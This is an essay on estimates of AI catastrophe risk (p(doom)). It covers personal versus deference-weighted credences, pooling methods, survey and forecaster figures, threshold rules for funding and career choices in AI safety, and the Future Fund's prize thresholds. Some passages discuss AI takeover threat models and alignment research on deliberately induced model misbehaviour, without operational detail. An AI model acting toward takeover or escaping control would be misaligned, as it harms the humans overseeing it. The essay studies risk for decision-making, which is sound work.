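# When personal and deference-weighted estimates of AI risk lead to different decisions

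## The two credences, and when a difference between them can change a choice

Estimates of the danger from AI differ enormously, even among people who work on it. A few researchers think AI will almost certainly lead to human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future, while others put the chance well below 1%. "AI catastrophe" here means either outcome, caused by AI, and people in the field call their estimate of its probability their p(doom).

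Anyone who follows the debate can end up with two estimates of AI risk. A *personal credence* is the probability a person reaches from the arguments and evidence alone. A *deference-weighted credence* is the probability they reach after also giving weight to what other informed people think. Somebody might find the case for catastrophe about as strong as the case against it and say 50 percent, then learn that the typical AI researcher says 5 percent and move most of the way toward that figure. Somebody else might start low and move up. Even when the two numbers differ tenfold, a person often doesn't need to decide which one to trust before choosing a job, a donation or a policy. Whether they do depends on the probability at which the better choice switches.

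### Where the distinction comes from

The idea dates from April 2008, when Rolf Nelson complained in a comment on Overcoming Bias, a group blog about human reasoning, that there was no accepted term for a person's opinion before factoring in everyone else's. Finney (2008) took up the complaint the same day in *Naming beliefs* and argued that such opinions are worth knowing even for people who intend to follow the majority. Readers proposed names, including "independent impression", but the term saw little use for years, according to EA Forum's *Independent impression*. Around 2017 several writers arrived at the same distinction separately. Lewis (2017), for example, separated credence "by my lights" from credence "all things considered" in *In defence of epistemic modesty*.

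The definitions now in common use come from *Independent impressions* (Aird, 2021). Under these definitions, a personal credence can take into account other people's reasons, as far as one knows them, and leaves out only the fact that those people believe what they do. The economist Robin Hanson pointed out in 2009 that this distinction blurs in practice. If one person looked up a fact last week and another half-remembers looking it up years ago, it is unclear which of them has their own impression and which is trusting a source.

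Aird states his personal credence openly but acts on the deference-weighted one. A commenter on his post argued for acting on the personal one, for two reasons. If everyone does so, a community's efforts spread out roughly as its opinions do, whereas people who all act on a similar blend of views may all work on the single most likely scenario. People also understand their own reasons better than other people's. Aird granted the second point but resisted the first, because people differ in what they are good at. If Alice is far better suited to the problem Bob thinks important, and Bob to the one Alice thinks important, both do better by swapping. The exchange did not settle the disagreement, which matters only when the two credences lead to different choices.

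### Turning two numbers into one

Lewis argues from symmetry for a strong form of deference, in which a person's own conviction counts for no more than that of any one equally competent judge. In his example, Adam and Beatrice are equally well informed and equally good at judging, and have told each other everything they know about whether a certain tree is an oak. Adam still gives a probability of 0.8 and Beatrice 0.4. An outsider who knew only this would have no reason to favour either, and would expect the smallest error from saying 0.6. Adam and Beatrice have no better reason to favour either estimate, so they should say 0.6 too. If Adam then raises the figure because the leaves look oak-like to him, he counts the leaves twice, since he already considered them in reaching 0.8.

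Splitting the difference in this way means taking the arithmetic mean. At equal weight, a personal credence of 50 percent and an opposing estimate of 5 percent average to (50 + 5)/2 = 27.5 percent. Another method takes the geometric mean (the square root of the product) of the odds. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not, so 50 percent is odds of 1 and 5 percent is odds of 1/19, or 0.053. Their geometric mean is 0.229, which converts back to a probability of 0.229/1.229, about 19 percent.

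For Adam and Beatrice, the choice of method hardly matters, since the geometric mean of odds gives 62 percent and the arithmetic mean of probabilities gives 60. The two methods differ more when one estimate is close to zero, because moving that estimate even closer to zero barely changes the arithmetic mean. If one estimate is 50 percent and the other drops from 5 percent to 0.38 percent, the arithmetic mean falls only from 27.5 to 25 percent, while the geometric mean of odds falls from 19 to about 6 percent.

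The weight given to each person can matter more than the formula used to combine their credences. If one person is at 50 percent and ten equally competent people are at 5 percent, the arithmetic mean is 9 percent and the geometric mean of odds gives 6 percent. A strongly deferential person can therefore move from 50 percent almost to 5. This assumes that the ten formed their views independently. Lewis gives an example in which people don't. Beatrice averages her view with Adam's, moves to 0.6 and announces that figure. Charlie, whose own view is 0.4, then averages it with Adam's view and his own. He gets 0.6, although the three personal credences average 0.53, because he has counted Adam's opinion one and a half times. This is why Lewis thinks the personal credence is usually the more helpful one to publish. For friends guessing the number of jelly beans in a jar, the post *Navigating disagreement*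 suggests asking each of them how they reached their first guess and how they used the guesses of others.

### How far informed estimates spread

A deference-weighted estimate depends on whom you defer to, and the candidates' estimates differ by more than a factor of a hundred. Some of that gap exists because they are answering different questions, so the wording of each question matters.

The figure of 5 percent comes from the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which has had four rounds (2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024), according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*. In the 2023 round, 1,321 researchers gave a probability for "future AI advances causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity, with no time limit. The median was 5 percent and the mean was 16.2 percent. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports that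 the middle 90 percent of answers ran from 0 to 70 percent. The mean is an arithmetic pool of all the answers, so a person who has resolved to defer completely to AI researchers still has to choose between 5 percent and 16.2 percent.

Small changes of wording also change the answers. In the 2022 round, one group gave a median of 10 percent to extinction or disempowerment from a failure to control AI, while another gave 5 percent to the same outcome from AI in general, even though the second risk includes the first. The likely explanation is that different people answered the two questions and the median was near the border between two round numbers. Another question was about an "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)" outcome, assuming that AI comes to outperform people at all tasks. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) cites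 the 2023 result for this question, in which 38 percent of respondents gave such an outcome at least a one-in-ten chance.

Forecasters with a good record give lower estimates. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022, brought together specialists in various risks and "superforecasters", people who had done unusually well at predicting events over short periods. *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* gives a median estimate for human extinction from any cause by 2100 of 6 percent among specialists and 1 percent among superforecasters. For a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years, the medians were 20 and 9 percent. For extinction caused by AI alone, Longterm Wiki's *Forecasting Research Institute* lists 3 percent for specialists and 0.38 percent for superforecasters, and it reports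 that months of structured debate barely narrowed the gap between the two groups.

Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, took these results seriously enough to give the institute $75,000. Schukraft (2023), in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, called them "the best recent challenge to our AI worldview". The results have since lost some authority. Longterm Wiki reports that, on questions about AI progress, superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7 percent to the outcomes that occurred, while the specialists had given 24.6 percent. Forecasters who underestimate the speed of AI progress don't necessarily underestimate its danger, but expecting slow progress gives them one less reason to expect catastrophe this century.

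*Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports on a follow-up project that recruited 22 people because they disagreed about the risk. The concerned side put the probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20 percent, and the sceptical side put it at 0.12 percent. The project defined existential catastrophe as extinction or an unrecoverable collapse of population or output. This is narrower than AI catastrophe as defined above, because it excludes a future in which people survive in large numbers but have lost control.

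The newest expert estimates depend heavily on how fast AI improves. Between May 19 and June 10, 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its standing panel how likely AI is to directly cause a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of the world's people within a five-year period. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that the median expert gave this a 2 percent chance by 2100 if AI progress to 2030 is slow and 10 percent if it is rapid. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) reports that the average forecast on the prediction platform Metaculus in March 2026 was 5 percent for human extinction or near-extinction by 2100 from any cause, with about 3 points of that from AI.

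People closest to the technology tend to give higher estimates. Scribner (2026), in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, collects estimates of 10 to 20 percent from Geoffrey Hinton, 10 to 25 percent from Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, around 20 percent from Elon Musk and 99.99 percent from the safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy, and warns that each may mean something different by doom. Hinton called such numbers wild guesses. CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026) adds an estimate specifically for the death of all humans. In a February 2026 survey of AI safety leaders, the median was 25 percent for extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience at a public event at Harvard University, asked a slightly altered version of the researchers'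 question beforehand, gave a mean of 50.5 percent and a median in the 40 to 60 percent band. The middle view is therefore 5 percent in one group and about 50 percent in another.

It is hard to say which group deserves deference. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, found that many AI experts are highly skilled in machine learning but have had little exposure to the core ideas of AI safety, which is a reason to discount the researchers' 5 percent estimate. But people who know the safety arguments well may have sought them out because they were already worried, just as the Harvard audience chose to attend. Lewis finds the same problem with belief in God. Most philosophers are atheists, while most philosophers of religion are theists, and he discounts the second group because of this kind of selection. He also concedes that sorting experts by how they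 came to their views begins to resemble judging the question for oneself.

Adding more estimates also doesn't help if they repeat the ones already counted. Kauk put the researchers' question to 241 language models and got a median of 10 percent, with the middle 90 percent of models between 3.5 and 15.8 percent. The models' answers varied less than people's do, but 18 percent of their explanations referred to surveys, experts or forecasters, and the published polls were probably in the training data. Counting the models as 241 further opinions would repeat Charlie's mistake on a much larger scale.

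### The threshold rule

Given how little these surveys settle, it would be convenient if the choice did not depend on them. Take a decision between doing something and leaving it alone. Call the probability of catastrophe *p*, the loss it would bring *L*, and the share of the risk that the action removes *r*. An action with *r* = 0.1 turns a 50 percent risk into 45 percent and a 5 percent risk into 4.5. Its expected gain is *p* × *r* × *L*. Let *C* be its cost in the same units as *L*, counting whatever else the money or time could have achieved (the opportunity cost). The action is worth taking when

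*p r L* > *C*, that is, when *p* > *C*/(*r L*).

The quantity *C*/(*r L*) is the *threshold credence*, the probability at which acting and not acting are equally good.

In an invented example, the loss is $100 trillion, a deliberately low figure roughly equal to one year of the world's output, and a programme would remove one ten-thousandth of the risk. Then *r L* is $10 billion. The programme's threshold is 1 percent if it costs $100 million and 20 percent if it costs $2 billion.

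| Probability of catastrophe | Expected gain | Worth $100 million? | Worth $2 billion? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.38 percent | $38 million | No | No |
| 5 percent | $500 million | Yes | No |
| 18.7 percent (5 and 50 pooled by odds) | $1.87 billion | Yes | No |
| 27.5 percent (5 and 50 averaged) | $2.75 billion | Yes | Yes |
| 50 percent | $5 billion | Yes | Yes |

The cheap programme is worth buying at a credence of 5 percent and at 50 percent. Any average of the two lies between them, whatever the weights and whichever mean one uses, so the programme is worth buying at every blend. A person torn between the two credences can therefore buy it without deciding how much to defer. This is guaranteed only between 5 and 50 percent, however, and someone who defers entirely to the superforecasters' 0.38 percent should turn the cheap programme down.

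With the expensive programme, however, even two people who agree to give both estimates equal weight will make different decisions if one averages probabilities and the other averages odds.

The argument assumes that the better choice switches at most once as the probability rises. This holds whenever *r*, *L* and *C* stay fixed while *p* changes, because the expected gain then rises linearly and can cross the cost only once. It can fail when the reason for a high probability is also a reason to expect little from the action. Suppose the programme costs $1.5 billion, and people who put the risk at 5 or 20 percent expect it to remove one ten-thousandth of that risk. Someone who puts the risk at 50 percent because the problem is very hard expects it to remove only one fifty-thousandth. The expected gains at 5, 20 and 50 percent are then $500 million, $2 billion and $1 billion, so the programme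 is worth buying at 20 percent but not at 5 or 50 percent.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, objects to p(doom) partly on these grounds. *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"* reproduces remarks in which he points out that people with the same number may picture the problem in wildly different ways, and that we need the probability of doom given a particular action. Others in the discussion defended asking for the number, though one agreed that the useful figures in practice are risks conditional on the facts about misalignment and on the strategy people adopt. Under the rule, *p* alone never determines a choice. Two people who both put *p* at 50 percent can disagree about *r* by a factor of a thousand, and their thresholds then differ by the same factor.

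### What the wrong credence costs

Suppose 5 percent is the right credence and a funder acts on 50. For the expensive programme, the funder pays $2 billion for an expected gain of $500 million, a loss of $1.5 billion. Suppose instead that 50 percent is right and the funder acts on 5. It saves $2 billion but forgoes an expected gain of $5 billion, a loss of $3 billion. When the threshold lies between the two credences, the loss from acting on the wrong one is *r L* times the distance between the right credence and the threshold. Otherwise there is no loss, as with the cheap programme, which the funder buys at either credence.

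Even then, the funder doesn't need to know exactly how much weight its own judgement deserves, only whether it deserves more than one third. Let *w* be the weight on 50 percent, with the rest on 5 percent. Buying the expensive programme is right when the expected loss from not buying it, *w* × $3 billion, exceeds the expected loss from buying it, (1 − *w*) × $1.5 billion, which happens when *w* is above one third. (The arithmetic mean gives the same result, since a weight of one third on 50 percent brings the average to exactly 20 percent.) Weights of 0.5 and 0.9 therefore lead to the same choice. At the break-even weight, learning for certain which credence was right would be worth $1 billion, and at any other weight it would be worth less.

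### Yes or no, how much, and in which direction

The rule so far applies to choices with two options, such as whether to take a job or whether to sign a treaty. Errors in a credence matter least in these choices, because a credence can be off by a factor of ten and still lead to the right option.

A choice about how much to spend has no single threshold. A higher probability nearly always calls for somewhat more spending, and how much more depends on how quickly returns fall off. If each doubling of the budget removes the same further slice of the risk, the best budget is proportional to *p*, so a person at 50 percent should spend ten times as much as a person at 5 percent. If the share of risk removed grows with the square root of spending, the best budget is proportional to the square of *p*, and the ratio is a hundred. If there is a limit on what money can usefully buy and both credences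 justify spending up to it, the budgets are equal. Under the doubling pattern, missing the best budget by a tenth wastes only about half a percent of that budget, because the last dollars are barely worth spending. With a tenfold error under the same pattern, someone who should spend 100 but spends 10 gives up a net benefit of about 140, and someone who should spend 10 but spends 100 loses about 67.

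Some actions, such as speeding up AI development, help at one probability of catastrophe and do harm at another. If AI goes well, a speed-up brings the benefits sooner, and these could be large. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* describes forecasts that include a ten-year jump in life expectancy under rapid progress. If AI goes badly, a speed-up brings the catastrophe sooner and leaves less time to prevent it. Suppose a given speed-up gains 1 unit of value in the first case and loses 4 in the second, and let *p* be the probability that AI goes badly. The expected value is then (1 − *p*) − 4*p*, or 1 − 5*p*, which is positive when *p* is below 20 percent and negative when it is above. This is a gain of 0.75 units at 5 percent and a loss of 1.5 units at 50 percent.

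Published thresholds for such choices are scarce. In *How should we think about the decision relevance of models estimating p(doom)?*, an anonymous questioner on the EA Forum looked for them and found mostly general remarks, including one writer's claim that the exact figure between 1 and 99 percent hardly changes priorities. The questioner made up an example to show what was missing: race to build advanced AI if the risk is under 2 percent, refuse if it is over 10, and in between keep racing as a last resort. Under those thresholds, a person who puts the risk at 5 percent and a person who puts it at 50 would give different advice.

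A mistake about direction is also worse than buying a useless safety programme, because a funder who wrongly speeds up AI makes things worse as well as losing the money. And when two donors on opposite sides of the threshold each act on their own credence, one may pay to speed up AI while the other pays to slow it down. If their efforts cancel out, the pace of development is the same as if both had kept their money.

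## Choosing to work on AI safety: whether a 1 percent risk is enough

A researcher deciding whether to enter AI safety faces a yes-or-no choice. Many people in the field think anyone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 1 percent or more has reason enough to join. If they are right, a researcher torn between 5 and 50 percent can take the job without working out how much to defer to other people's estimates.

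### What follows from a 1 percent risk

Neel Nanda, who researches the inner workings of AI models, wrote *Simplify EA Pitches to “Holy Shit, X-Risk”* (2022) for people who introduce newcomers to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources. He argues that most of the movement's advice follows from two estimates: at least a 1 percent chance that AI causes human extinction within his lifetime, and at least a 0.1 percent chance that a pandemic does. He thinks either estimate, if true, can justify spending a career on that risk.

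Nanda's argument doesn't rely on counting future generations. He has some sympathy for the person-affecting view, which counts only people who exist now or will exist whatever we choose. He also points out that people already want bridges and planes to fail far less often than one time in a thousand. His own estimate for AI is 10 to 20 percent, so his choice of career doesn't depend on whether 1 percent is enough. He accepts that a reasonable person could agree with his estimates and still think global poverty or factory farming is a bigger problem, or not want to spend their life on disasters that may never happen.

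The writer who claimed that the exact figure between 1 and 99 percent hardly changes priorities was mainly ranking problems. The writer thought nuclear war, pandemics and other catastrophes were each less than 1 percent likely to destroy humanity's future, so AI would rank first whether its risk was 1 percent or 99 percent. A reader replied that the biggest risk isn't necessarily the best one to work on, because its size has to be multiplied by how much people can change it. The writer agreed, and knew of no work estimating how much different projects would reduce the risk.

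In *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research*, the philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell draws the weaker conclusion that AI risk calls for urgent investigation and precautions. He assumes that humanity will sooner or later build artificial superintelligence, and that a reasonable person should allow at least a 1 percent chance of this within five years. He argues that nobody can be confident humanity would long survive it, and that we shouldn't neglect credible near-term risks to our survival. He leaves open what form the investigation and precautions should take, because he is addressing people who think the subject isn't worth discussing.

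Chappell's 1 percent is the chance of building a dangerous technology, which is higher than the chance of a catastrophe. If superintelligence has a 1 percent chance of arriving and a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe if it does, the risk of catastrophe is 0.1 percent. That could still justify a government inquiry or a few weekends of reading. A career is a far larger commitment, so justifying one also requires a premise about what it would achieve.

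### A likely disaster that one person cannot prevent

The benefit of working on a risk depends on how much the work reduces it, as well as on the size of the risk. *You don't have to be an AI doomer to support AI safety* puts the chance that AI dooms humanity within 15 years at 2.76 percent, and values human survival at no less than $1 quadrillion. It argues that even someone who puts the risk at one in a thousand should be willing to pay $1 trillion to fight it. That price is right only if the trillion dollars removes the whole risk. If it removes a hundredth of the risk, the expected benefit is $10 billion.

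The same mistake appears in arguments about whether AI safety is a Pascal's mugging, in which somebody gives up something valuable for a minuscule chance of an enormous payoff. Critics sometimes say it is, and defenders sometimes reply that it can't be because catastrophe is quite likely. Elliott Thornley (2026), in *AI safety can be a Pascal's mugging even if p(doom) is high*, thinks both are wrong. In his example, everyone knows that God will flip a coin at the end of time to decide whether all of humanity goes to heaven or hell. A stranger offers to make the coin land on heaven in exchange for a wallet. The 50 percent probability of hell is no reason to hand over the wallet, because what matters is the probability that paying changes the outcome, and the stranger almost certainly can't affect the coin.

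Thornley nevertheless thinks that AI safety passes this test, because the outcome is far from settled and his readers are at most about four steps of acquaintance away from presidents and the heads of AI companies. This is weak support, since many people are a few steps from a president and hardly any of them affect what the president does.

One of Thornley's readers gave a better reason: many tiny contributions can add up to a large one. If 10,000 people together cut the risk by 10 percentage points, each cuts it by 1 in 100,000 on average. If they all refuse because that is too small to bother with, the whole reduction is lost. Another reader noted that people often raise the mugging objection about what society should do. Thornley agreed that pointing to a high risk is a good answer in that case, since it is fairly uncontroversial that the world or the US government could reduce a high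 risk if it tried.

Small probabilities are also normal in safety work. In *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian*, Lewis (2023) puts the chance that an engine failure causes a fatal crash at no more than one in a million flights. Skipping one briefing raises that chance by far less than one in a million, yet most people admire pilots who prepare carefully for emergencies they will probably never see. Airlines can learn which precautions work from decades of accident records, but AI safety researchers have no record of averted catastrophes, so their chance of making a difference is much harder to estimate.

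### Whether the field needs another person

One critic of Chappell's argument would reject a career in AI safety even if the risk from AI were 1 percent. He or she argued that the problem isn't neglected, since AI companies, governments and universities already take it seriously, and that it isn't tractable, because nobody can research a technology that doesn't exist. Chappell answered the critic's doubts about timing but said he didn't know enough about safety research to judge whether it works.

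The evidence on staffing mostly goes against the critic. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) counts about 1,100 full-time workers, 600 of them technical, up from a total of about 400 in 2022. A reader noticed that each update raised the figures for earlier years and suggested that the true number might be 50 to 100 percent higher. Even 2,200 people would be a small field for a problem of this size. *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (Olson, 2026) estimates that the people working to make AI safe might fit on a single transatlantic flight.

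Tractability is harder to judge. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* describes how researchers now deliberately produce misbehaviour in real models and test which methods remove it. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the safety group Redwood Research, told Transformer that basic methods of using AI to supervise stronger AI had worked better than he expected. But Jan Leike, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, said in the same article that researchers were still working "on easy mode" because the models were not yet really superhuman. *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* guesses that the work is 10 to 20 percent done and doubts that the rest will be finished in time.

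Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, estimates the risk of an AI takeover at 75 percent if almost nobody tries to prevent it and 7 percent if the world makes a serious, coordinated effort, a reduction of about nine tenths. But most of that difference depends on how much governments and AI companies are willing to do, and one researcher has little influence over that.

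Safety work can also do harm when a developer tolerates more risk than society should, as *When is AI safety research harmful?* describes. Suppose a company will release a system only if it thinks the risk is below 10 percent. Without safety research the risk is 15 percent, so the company holds the system back. If research lowers the risk to 9 percent, the company releases the system, and the world faces a 9 percent risk that it would otherwise have avoided, at least for a while. Someone who expects this to be the usual result should avoid that kind of research however likely they think catastrophe is, because a higher probability only makes the harm larger.

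### What one more researcher adds

*Microdooms averted by working on AI safety* estimates how much one person's career in the field reduces existential risk. A microdoom is a one-in-a-million probability of existential catastrophe. The post's main model assumes that a field of 100,000 people would cut the risk by 20 percentage points, and that the benefit grows with the logarithm of the number of people. With about 350 people already in the field, one more averts 49 microdooms. The gain from one more person is inversely proportional to the number already there, so at 1,100 people it falls to about 16 microdooms.

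If a catastrophe would kill everyone, one microdoom is worth 8,000 present lives in expectation, and 16 are worth about 128,000. But the 20 points are an assumption, and the other inputs are uncertain too. One reader objected that much research has little value and that somebody else would have done some of it anyway. Another cited a 2011 argument by Holden Karnofsky, then at the charity evaluator GiveWell, against taking such estimates literally even when they are unbiased. A speculative calculation with an enormous result should influence us much less than a well-tested one.

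In the discussion of *Expected impact of a career in AI safety under different opinions*, a reader considered what would follow if each doubling of the total effort removed 5 to 10 percent of the remaining risk. Adding one person to 1,100 is about 0.13 percent of a doubling, so that person would remove 66 to 131 millionths of the risk. The microdoom model gives 32 millionths if the total risk is 50 percent. These guesses are fairly close, but neither is based on a measurement.

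People also differ greatly in how much they contribute. When the microdoom post assumes that 10 percent of the people do 90 percent of the good, the average person in a field of 350 averts 286 microdooms and the median person averts 31. The career analysis argues that newcomers should use the average, because they don't yet know where they will fall. A reader disagreed, arguing that somebody with published research and a place on a top doctoral programme already has good evidence of being above the median.

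### How the gain changes with the risk

The microdoom post assumes a risk above 20 percent, so its figures don't carry over directly to someone who puts the risk at 5 percent. In the simplest case, a career removes a fixed share of the risk, so it removes ten times as much when the risk is 50 percent as when it is 5 percent.

An S-shaped curve gives a different result. Its usual name in these debates, the logistic success curve, comes from *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, a dialogue that Yudkowsky published in November 2017. Suppose humanity survives if the total amount of good safety work, *x*, exceeds the difficulty of the problem, which nobody knows. If our guesses about the difficulty follow a logistic distribution (a bell-shaped curve) centred on *d*, the probability of survival is

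1/(1 + e^(−(*x* − *d*))).

The curve for the probability of survival is nearly flat when *x* is far below *d*, because a little more work barely helps when catastrophe is almost certain. It is steep when *x* is close to *d*, and flat again once survival is almost certain. Its slope is the probability of survival times the probability of catastrophe, or *p*(1 − *p*). The slope is 0.25 at a risk of 50 percent and 0.0475 at a risk of either 5 or 95 percent, so the same work reduces the risk about five times as much at 50 percent as at 5 or 95 percent.

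The table shows how many microdooms one career averts under each assumption, with both set to 16 at a risk of 50 percent.

| Probability of catastrophe | Fixed share of the risk | S-shaped curve |
|---|---|---|
| 0.38 percent | 0.12 | 0.24 |
| 1 percent | 0.32 | 0.63 |
| 5 percent | 1.6 | 3.0 |
| 50 percent | 16 | 16 |
| 95 percent | 30 | 3.0 |
| 99 percent | 32 | 0.63 |

The two assumptions differ only by a factor of about two when the risk is low, but by far more when it is close to 100 percent. On the S-shaped curve, someone who agrees with Yampolskiy's estimate of 99.99 percent should expect a safety career to achieve about a hundredth as much as someone who puts the risk at 1 percent would expect.

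A commenter in the discussion of the "1 to 99 percent" argument wrongly claimed that cutting the risk from 10 to 1 percent and cutting it from 99 to 90 percent both multiply the expected value of the future by ten. The first cut raises the chance of survival from 90 to 99 percent, a factor of 1.1, while the second raises it from 1 to 10 percent, a factor of 10. Both cuts add 9 percentage points to the chance of survival, so they are equally valuable. On the S-shaped curve they also take the same amount of work, since each divides the odds of catastrophe by 11. If each unit of work instead removes a fixed share of the remaining risk, the first cut is much harder, because it has to remove 90 percent of the risk and the second about 9 percent.

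The curve also assumes that a person's guesses about the difficulty cluster around one value. Someone might instead say 50 percent because they think the problem is equally likely to be easy, with a 1 percent risk, or hopeless, with a 99 percent risk. The slope is 0.0099 in both cases, so a career is worth about 1/25 as much as it is to someone who thinks the outcome could easily go either way.

A person who defers by giving equal weight to a view at 5 percent and a view at 50 percent should average the gains that the two views imply. The slopes at those two credences average 0.149, but the slope at the average credence, 27.5 percent, is 0.199. Averaging the probabilities first therefore overstates the value of the career by about a third.

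### Which research to do

The "1 to 99 percent" writer also doubted that the credence would change which projects are worth funding, and asked for examples of projects that make sense at only one end of the range. Transformer describes two researchers whose cases suggest that it can at least change how people see their own work. Adrià Garriga-Alonso left his AI safety job in December 2025 because he thought current methods would be enough and saw "no point" in more speculative alignment research. A month later David Dalrymple, a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, lowered his estimate of AI-caused extinction from 40–50 percent to 5–8 percent, even if alignment research makes no further progress. He is optimistic about using AI to oversee AI, partly because current models turned out better aligned than he had expected.

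*Ten Levels of AI Alignment Difficulty* explains why the choice of project depends on more than the overall risk estimate. If alignment is technically easy, the main dangers are misuse, reckless developers and institutional mistakes. If it is moderately hard, technical research matters more. Two people who put the risk at 50 percent could therefore choose very different projects, because one expects nobody to solve the technical problem and the other expects careless companies to ignore a solution that exists. Someone who puts the risk at 5 percent and worries mostly about carelessness might choose the same project as the second person.

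Greenblatt makes a similar distinction in his plans. He thinks most work should go into scenarios in which AI companies make only a limited effort at safety, such as one where a small team inside a company has little support. If almost nobody inside the companies is trying, he thinks the priority should be building political will. A researcher choosing between a technical and a policy post therefore needs to know which of these situations is likely, which they can't infer from the total probability of catastrophe. *Understanding how hard alignment is may be the most important research direction right now* goes further and argues that finding out how hard the problem is may be worth more in the short term than trying to solve it.

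### When another career is better

The case for working on AI safety depends partly on what the person would do otherwise. *Expected impact of a career in AI safety under different opinions* tested how far its author's views would have to change before the career stopped looking valuable. It took an unusual combination of confident beliefs: that the field will have plenty of staff, that its work is very unlikely to help, and that humanity will very probably go extinct soon anyway. But the comparison was mainly with an ordinary academic career. When a reader mentioned biosecurity and other careers that protect the long-term future, the author had no idea whether those careers were more or less valuable than AI safety.

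Suppose someone could instead take a well-paid job and donate $25,000 a year for 30 years to charities that save a life for $5,000, roughly the cost at GiveWell's top charities. Their donations would save 150 lives, or 600 if they gave $100,000 a year. If we count only the 8 billion people alive today and assume that a catastrophe kills them all, the threshold credence, above which the safety career saves more lives in expectation, is the number of lives saved by donating divided by the product of 8 billion and the share of the risk that the safety career removes.

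| Share of the risk removed by one career | Threshold if donating saves 150 lives | Threshold if donating saves 600 lives |
|---|---|---|
| 30 millionths | 0.06 percent | 0.25 percent |
| 3 millionths | 0.6 percent | 2.5 percent |
| 0.3 millionths | 6 percent | 25 percent |
| 0.03 millionths | 62 percent | Donating is always better |

The top row is close to the microdoom model's estimate. If that estimate is right, a 1 percent risk is easily enough to justify a career in AI safety. For the donor who would save 150 lives, the career must remove at least 1.9 millionths of the risk, and for the higher earner, at least 7.5 millionths.

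The difference between a credence of 5 percent and one of 50 percent changes the smaller donor's decision only if the share is between about 0.04 and 0.4 millionths. Above that range they should join at either credence, and below it they should keep donating. Informed people could easily disagree about the share by a factor of a thousand, so most of them would do better to spend their time finding out what they would contribute than working out how much to defer.

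A person can fall in the sensitive range for ordinary reasons. If the job would otherwise go to someone nine tenths as good, the share of the job's impact that the person adds falls to a tenth and the threshold rises tenfold. *Advice to pivot into AI safety is likely miscalibrated* finds that the size of this reduction depends on how talent varies. The gap between a successful applicant and the person they displace stays modest, however many people apply, if the best candidates are only somewhat better than the rest. But if a few candidates are vastly better, winning a very competitive job is evidence of being one of them, and the expected gap grows with the number of applicants.

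Looking for the job also costs money. The same post describes Alice, a software engineer in her mid-thirties who gives away about a tenth of her income and has saved enough to spend six months trying to switch. An attempt that will probably fail can still be worth making, but only if success would do enough good to make up for the chance of failure. Suppose the smaller donor spends $50,000 on the search, enough to save 10 lives, and has a one-in-ten chance of getting a job. To justify the attempt, the career would have to save 100 more lives than donating would. At a share of 0.3 millionths, this raises the threshold from 6 to about 10 percent.

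The S-shaped curve can also produce an upper threshold. If the career removes 0.3 millionths of the risk when the risk is low, it beats the smaller donor's alternative only when the risk is between 6.7 and 93.3 percent, so someone who puts the risk at 99 percent would do more good by donating. The upper threshold disappears if the catastrophe would come soon, because it would also kill the children whom the donations had saved. Both careers then lose value in the same proportion as the chance of survival falls.

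Counting future generations lowers all the thresholds in the table, since extinction would then mean the loss of far more than 8 billion lives. Counting them makes less difference when the other career also prevents extinction. Suppose a virologist accepts Nanda's minimum of 0.1 percent for the risk of extinction from a pandemic. If the share of that risk she could remove is 20 times the share of AI risk she could remove, she should switch to AI when she puts its risk above 2 percent, so she should switch whether her estimate is 5 percent or 50 percent. If it is 100 times as large, the threshold is 10 percent, which is between those two estimates, so she needs to decide how much to defer.

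Some people in the field face a choice that doesn't depend on their estimate of the risk. *Rethinking the value of working on AI safety* argues that nobody knows how effective direct work is, and suggests earning money to donate as one alternative. If the donations also go to AI safety, both options remove some share of the same risk, and the better one is whichever removes more. Someone who puts the risk at 5 percent and someone who puts it at 50 percent should therefore make the same choice if they agree about the shares.

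## Dividing a philanthropic budget: the Future Fund's published thresholds

A foundation may agree that a 1 percent risk justifies work on AI safety and still not know how much to spend on it. Work on pandemics, malaria and farm animal welfare competes for the same budget, and a tenfold difference in the estimated risk from AI will usually change the best split. In September 2022, the Future Fund published its own estimates and the probabilities that would significantly change its thinking.

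### The prize

The Future Fund, the philanthropic fund of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, offered $500,000 to anyone whose new analysis moved one of its estimates about artificial general intelligence (AGI) to a stated threshold, and $1.5 million for a much larger change. It defined AGI roughly as AI that can do any job a person can do, at a cost of $25 an hour or less.

| Proposition | Estimate in 2022 | Thresholds for $500,000 | Thresholds for $1.5 million |
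|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 15 percent | 7 or 35 percent | Below 3 or above 75 percent |
| AGI arrives by January 1, 2043 | 20 percent | 10 or 45 percent | Below 3 or above 75 percent |
| AGI arrives by January 1, 2100 | 60 percent | 30 percent | None |

Catastrophe here means that humanity goes extinct or drastically curtails its future potential because it loses control of AGI. The fund thought better answers could change where hundreds of millions of dollars went.

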